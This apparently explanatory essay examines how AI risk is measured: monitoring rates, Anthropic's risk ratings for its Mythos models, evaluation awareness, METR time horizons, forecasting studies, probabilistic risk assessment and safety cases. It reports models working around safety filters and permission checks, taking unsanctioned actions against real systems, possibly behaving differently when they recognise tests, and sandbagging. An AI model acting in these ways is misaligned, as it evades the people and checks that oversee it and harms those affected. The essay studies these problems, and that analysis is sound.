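Monitoring gives some direct evidence of how models behave in use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, the version before 5.2, reports that the model sometimes worked around safety filters or broken permission checks while employees were trying it out, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. At ten million responses a day, a rate just under 0.01% would mean almost 1,000 cases a day. Monitors also miss some cases, so the true rate could be higher.

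The real incidents of 2026 don't give an obvious rate either. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five, during British government tests with live internet access. That was an unusually dangerous setting. In its wider search for other incidents, Anthropic found four in roughly 481 million transcripts, or about one in 120 million. But it had deliberately included records of many kinds, many of them from harmless settings, and a model with no internet connection can't break into anyone's computer.

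### How a rate becomes "low"

Anthropic gives its overall judgement of the risk of catastrophic harm from a model's misalignment in words. Putting its ratings beside the Siren results gives a surprising table:

| Model | Misaligned use in Siren | Rating of alignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 25.8% | Very low |
| Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | 12.7% | Low |
| Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) | 0.6–1.6% | Low |

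The risk rating got worse as the models' behaviour in the test improved. (The summary of Mythos 5's system card at first gave the risk as "low", and Anthropic corrected it to "very low".) Anthropic changed the rating in September because, it said, recent incidents had increased its uncertainty. That reason was separate from the Siren results, which it published only in November.

This is a sensible reason. Someone who discovers that her smoke alarm has no battery should worry more about fire, even if the house is no more likely to burn. But a single word doesn't show whether the danger has grown or the assessor has become less sure. Reporting the strength of knowledge separately, as Aven advises, would have helped. Anthropic was a little more informative in April, when it called the risk from an earlier model, Mythos Preview, "very low, but higher than for previous models".

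Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) gives the reasoning behind these words in eight main claims. They include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that undetected severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely. If such misalignment did exist, the report considers it "somewhat likely" that other protections would prevent a catastrophe.

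Readers can reasonably get quite different risks from those phrases. If "very unlikely" means 5% and "somewhat likely" means 60%, the chance that misalignment occurs and nothing stops it is 0.05 × 0.4, or 2%. If they mean 1% and 80%, it is 0.2%.

Combining the evidence also takes judgement. Anthropic supports the claim about unnoticed misalignment with its experience of earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly, a review of the actual training, and tests of the finished models. Suppose two such checks would each miss a badly misaligned model 20% of the time. Both would miss it 4% of the time if they fail for unrelated reasons, but still 20% of the time if they fail for the same reason, in which case the second check adds nothing. Anthropic lists several ways its argument could be wrong, including that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

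In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who reviews each of these system cards at length, writes that the ratings "ultimately" come down to "vibes", although he tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk is low. One of his complaints is about a biology exercise in which experts graded plans that teams had written with the model's help. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided that the model was below its threshold for the more serious category of biological risk. Mowshowitz asks what score would have put the model above that threshold.

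He has a point, because a company that names the score in advance can't quietly change it later. Yet assessors sometimes have good reasons to set a result aside. On a test of running influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range for Anthropic's "Tier 2" of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, because the test seemed too easy for its scores to distinguish between strong models and the targets were simulated people. Both are fair objections to drawing conclusions about real use from the test, but a company could raise them against almost any worrying score.

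### Wrong answers out of how many?

Even a simple test of factual knowledge requires a choice of denominator, like the choice between deaths per ton and deaths per miner. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes a "hallucination rate" for AI models. Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, this is the share it answered wrongly instead of admitting that it didn't know. In November 2026 the firm put this rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. A month earlier it had reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

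Someone could easily take the first figure to mean that Astra is wrong more than half the time. The share of *all* questions that a model gets wrong is

$$\text{errors} = \text{hallucination rate} \times (1 - \text{accuracy})$$

where accuracy is the share it answers correctly. The table applies this to the three published rates, with invented accuracies of 60% for a model with the highest rate and 40% for the other two:

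| Hallucination rate | Accuracy (invented) | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59% | 60% | 24% | 28% |
| 50% | 40% | 30% | 43% |
| 11% | 40% | 7% | 14% |

The model with the worst hallucination rate now makes fewer errors than the second because it has fewer chances to guess. This happens only if the share of questions it fails is less than 85% of the second model's share. To make as few errors as the third model, which answers 40% of the questions correctly and guesses on 11% of the rest, it would have to answer almost 89% correctly.

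The hallucination rate is useful to a developer who wants to train a model to admit ignorance, while the last column is more useful to someone who relies on whatever answers she gets. Anthropic's own tests showed a similar trade-off. Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5, and gave both more correct answers and more incorrect ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many right answers it takes to make up for a wrong one, and that number is presumably higher in a pharmacy than in a pub quiz. None of the columns measures harm, since a wrong date in an essay and a wrong dose of medicine each count as one error.

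### Models that recognise a test

AI models can recognise that they may be undergoing a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A model that does so might behave differently than it would in use, whereas a safety valve opens at the same pressure whether or not an inspector is watching.

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic tried to measure how often awareness of a test shaped a real choice, using an automated investigator to look at the model's internal states. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) reports that this happened in 43% of test transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. In the post, cheema complains that Anthropic says little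 about in which direction awareness shifted those choices, or by how much.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of tests. If awareness of being tested has no effect, the rate without it is also 1%. In the worst case, the model always behaves well when awareness affects it, so all the misbehaviour comes from the remaining tests. The rate in those tests is then about 1.8% if awareness affects 43% of all tests, and 25% if it affects 96%. A fairly safe model and a dangerous one could therefore produce the same result, and running more of the same tests wouldn't help to tell them apart.

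Conversely, a model that treats its environment as simulated may do things in a test that it would not do to a customer. Some Claude models attacked real systems in 2026 partly because they treated those systems as simulated.

Experts disagree about how much of the recent improvement in models' behavior comes from the models detecting that they are being evaluated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the British institute agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but differed over whether newer models behaved better for this reason or because of improved training. According to 杨, O'Rahilly and Kaviani's colleagues suspect that training on boundaries helped in Siren, but they haven't fully explained the improvement.

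A similar problem came to light in 2015, when Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Investigators caught the company by measuring exhaust on the road. Volkswagen's software was deliberately written to do this, whereas AI models become able to recognise tests as they grow more capable, even if nobody intends it. Measuring behaviour in real use is also harder with AI, because the worst behaviour may be too rare or too harmful to wait for. Researchers can instead vary how realistic a test is and see whether the model's behaviour changes. The model can be aware of the test, provided that this awareness doesn't affect its behaviour.

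### Capabilities that outgrow the tests

Tests of what a model is *able* to do become too easy as models improve. The evaluator METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes in half of its attempts, based on how long a skilled person would take. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

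At that pace, time horizons grow tenfold in a year, so a test that was demanding in November 2026 would need tasks of around 270 hours, or almost seven weeks of full-time work, to remain demanding a year later. If a tester asked five experts to attempt each of 50 such tasks to find out how long people take, the attempts would require about 34 person-years of work, and there would probably be better models by the time the experts finished.

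The tasks behind the 27-hour figure also have answers that someone can check. Much important research work, such as choosing a question worth asking, has no checkable answer, though METR found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too. A model that succeeds half the time on a 27-hour task may be very useful to a researcher who can discard the failures but unacceptable to a hospital that can't.

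A time horizon measures ability in tests, but METR has also tried to estimate AI's effect in use. According to Mowshowitz, METR judged that AI was speeding up AI research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. This estimate is closer to the worry about AI building better AI, but it is much less certain than a test score because nobody can observe Anthropic doing the same work without its models. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 did not cross its threshold for automated research, but Mowshowitz thinks the model should have counted as crossing it.

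### Forecasting catastrophes

For the worst harms there are no outcomes to count, so most of the numbers come from forecasters. In the summer and autumn of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It recruited 80 experts on various dangers and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting contests about world events. They made forecasts alone, then tried to persuade each other in teams. At the end, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38% and the median AI expert put it at 3%, a gap that months of debate had hardly narrowed.

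The institute tried to find out why in a later study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It had eleven people who were concerned about AI and eleven sceptics discuss the question for about eight weeks. The median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% among the sceptics. Neither group changed its estimate much, although both came to understand the other's arguments fairly well.

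They also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, they expected the answer to narrow the twenty-point gap by only about one percentage point.

Bayes's rule helps to explain why. To move from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic needs evidence that is about 200 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Suppose something happens that both groups agree is ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming. The sceptics should then go from 0.12% to 1.2%, and the concerned group from 20% to 71%. Both groups are more worried, but the gap between them has grown from about 20 percentage points to about 70.

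The study traced much of the disagreement to differences in worldview. Sceptics tended to start from how rarely anything has threatened to wipe out humanity and how slowly technology usually changes society. Concerned participants gave more weight to the idea that people would be creating something more intelligent than themselves, for which there are few historical comparisons. This is the reference class problem again, and we can't tell from humanity's long record of survival whether that record is the right comparison for AI.

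But the two groups were much closer on a broader question. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance, and the median concerned participant 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. Their estimates differed by a factor of 1.3 on this definition of disaster, compared with more than 160 on the narrower one. Whether experts appear to "wildly disagree" or largely agree about AI risk therefore depends on which definition a report uses.

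In 2025 the institute checked the 2022 tournament's short-term forecasts and found that both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The typical superforecaster had expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the typical expert in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The experts were less wrong here, which is a small reason to trust them more about AI. However, people who did well on the short-term questions overall were not noticeably more or less worried about extinction. A record of forecasting exam results may also be weak evidence of skill at forecasting what people and governments will do with the systems.

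Another of the institute's 2025 studies comes closest to linking a test result to a harm. In it, 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance in a given year of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but a model available in April 2025 seems to have done so already. With controls on AI models and compulsory checks on orders for synthetic DNA, the experts' estimate fell back to 0.4%.

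In that study, the test result raised the estimated risk fivefold, and safeguards that would not change the test score removed most of the increase. These estimates are still opinions about an event that has never happened in this form. Their advantage over a bare "3% by 2100" is that someone can dispute a particular part, for example by showing that laboratories fail for reasons the troubleshooting test doesn't cover.

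### Tracing the path to harm

Nuclear and aerospace engineers also break rare accidents into steps. Their method, probabilistic risk assessment, estimates the probability of each event on the way to an accident and combines them. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version for general-purpose AI. The assessor traces how each of a system's capabilities, knowledge and access to tools could lead to harm to society, and also works backwards from the harm. She then places the likelihood and severity of each scenario in broad bands, such as powers of ten, writes down her evidence and assumptions, and enters the results in a report card.

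The method contributes most to the steps after the test, because it makes the assessor explain how a model's behaviour would affect somebody. For example, a theft of data might require that a customer's sandbox is faulty, that the model exploits the fault, and that no monitor stops it. If each step has a probability between 1% and 10%, the chance of a theft per run is between one in a million and one in 1,000. At a million runs a month, the expected number of thefts is between one and 1,000. That range is very wide, but an assessor who could narrow the range for one step would know which research to fund.

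Wisakanto and colleagues explain why this method suits AI less well than it suits a power station. Nobody can yet divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as engineers can divide a power station into generators, cables and breakers. An AI system can also fail in ways that the diagram doesn't show, and they compare assessing one to modelling a control system "whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself". A more capable model is better at finding faults in sandboxes and may also be better at getting past monitors, so multiplying three separately estimated probabilities could give a figure that is much too low. The assessor still has to judge which scenarios to include and how to compare the severity of, say, a theft and a death.

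Flehmig and colleagues focus on the people around the system, adding a factor to Kaplan and Garrick's table for how well the technology, the operators and the organisation fit together. A value below 1 means a good fit that reduces the risk, 1 means no effect, and the maximum is 2. In their example, an AI system at a station where ships take on liquid hydrogen warns the control room when the gas is about to reach a flammable concentration. The usual calculation gives a lower risk if engineers add equipment to monitor the AI. But some of that benefit may disappear if the operators aren't trained to understand the equipment, or if they come to rely on it and stop paying attention.

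This addresses how people use a system, which tests of the model alone leave out. But it is hard to see why the factor should stop at 2, when the surroundings in Siren changed Mythos 5's rate of misaligned use by a factor of more than 250. Assessors would also have to decide how to weigh a good safety culture against a confusing screen. Flehmig and colleagues have so far illustrated the idea with only one qualitative case.

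### Choosing tests and reporting doubt

Other proposals are meant to improve the tests themselves. European law requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, but bars officials from imposing excessive burdens. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) draw on workshops held by the European Commission's AI Office to work out how much testing is justified. They argue that a test should first be suitable, meaning realistic, sensitive to differences between models, specific to the risk, and rigorous. It should also be necessary, meaning that no less burdensome test is equally informative. Finally, its burden shouldn't clearly outweigh the value of its results.

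HonestCyberEval, BountyBench and CyberGym test whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. HonestCyberEval is cheap and points the model to the relevant code. BountyBench is closer to the conditions in which security experts work, and CyberGym covers more weaknesses but costs more. A regulator could begin with HonestCyberEval, because a model that fails even with that much help is unlikely to succeed against real software. If the model passes, the regulator can require a harder test.

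This would save a lot of money, and it explains why a low score on an easy test can be reassuring while a high one is inconclusive. But a low score is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found none, but a regulator who relied on cheap tests would need some way to check for it. The approach mainly strengthens the evidence from testing, though its demand for realism helps a little in drawing conclusions about actual use. Mougan and colleagues accept that it will take a "normative judgment" to decide how much information is enough and what burden it is worth.

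Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, found a more basic fault in tests of hiring software. Only one of 21 common fairness measures could express the probability of an unfair outcome, and 75% of the results they reviewed included no estimate of variability.

They illustrate the problem with an American rule of thumb, under which hiring is unfair if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's. Suppose two programs have the same average ratio, 0.85, but one program's ratio varies more between batches of applicants. If the ratios follow a bell curve, about 16% of batches are unfair by this rule for a program with a standard deviation of 0.05, and about 31% for one with a standard deviation of 0.1.

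Wilson and colleagues want researchers to report this variation, along with how strong their knowledge is. Doing so presents the test result more honestly and gives employers a better idea of what to expect in use, provided their applicants resemble those in the study. The 0.8 threshold comes from legal tradition, and Wilson and colleagues know of no evidence that it identifies unfairness better than 0.7 or 0.9 would. The ratio also leaves out what happens to the people the program rejects, such as whether they find another job within a week.

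### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began to require one for each offshore oil and gas platform after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator must make the argument, and the regulator tries to find fault with it. Anthropic's chain of claims in the *Risk Report* is close to a safety case.

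In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted arguments that an AI system is safe into four types. A developer can argue that a model isn't able to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy enough not to try, or that other trustworthy AI systems have judged it safe. The first type depends on tests of ability and gets weaker as models improve. Developers then have to rely more on evidence of a model's good behaviour, which is the evidence that evaluation awareness weakens most.

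A safety case is the only one of these remedies that has to cover every step from the test to the harm, so it can expose a missing step, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence. One of Anthropic's eight claims is that its "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that the company has thought of the dangers that matter, and no test can establish that. Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

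A safety case is only as reliable as the criticism it has been put through. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all fourteen people on board. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe, because it had flown for decades, and had left many hazards unexamined. A developer that has already announced a release date will be tempted to assess its model in the same way. Anthropic's report includes a review by Claude, which may well catch errors, but Claude is also the subject of the report.
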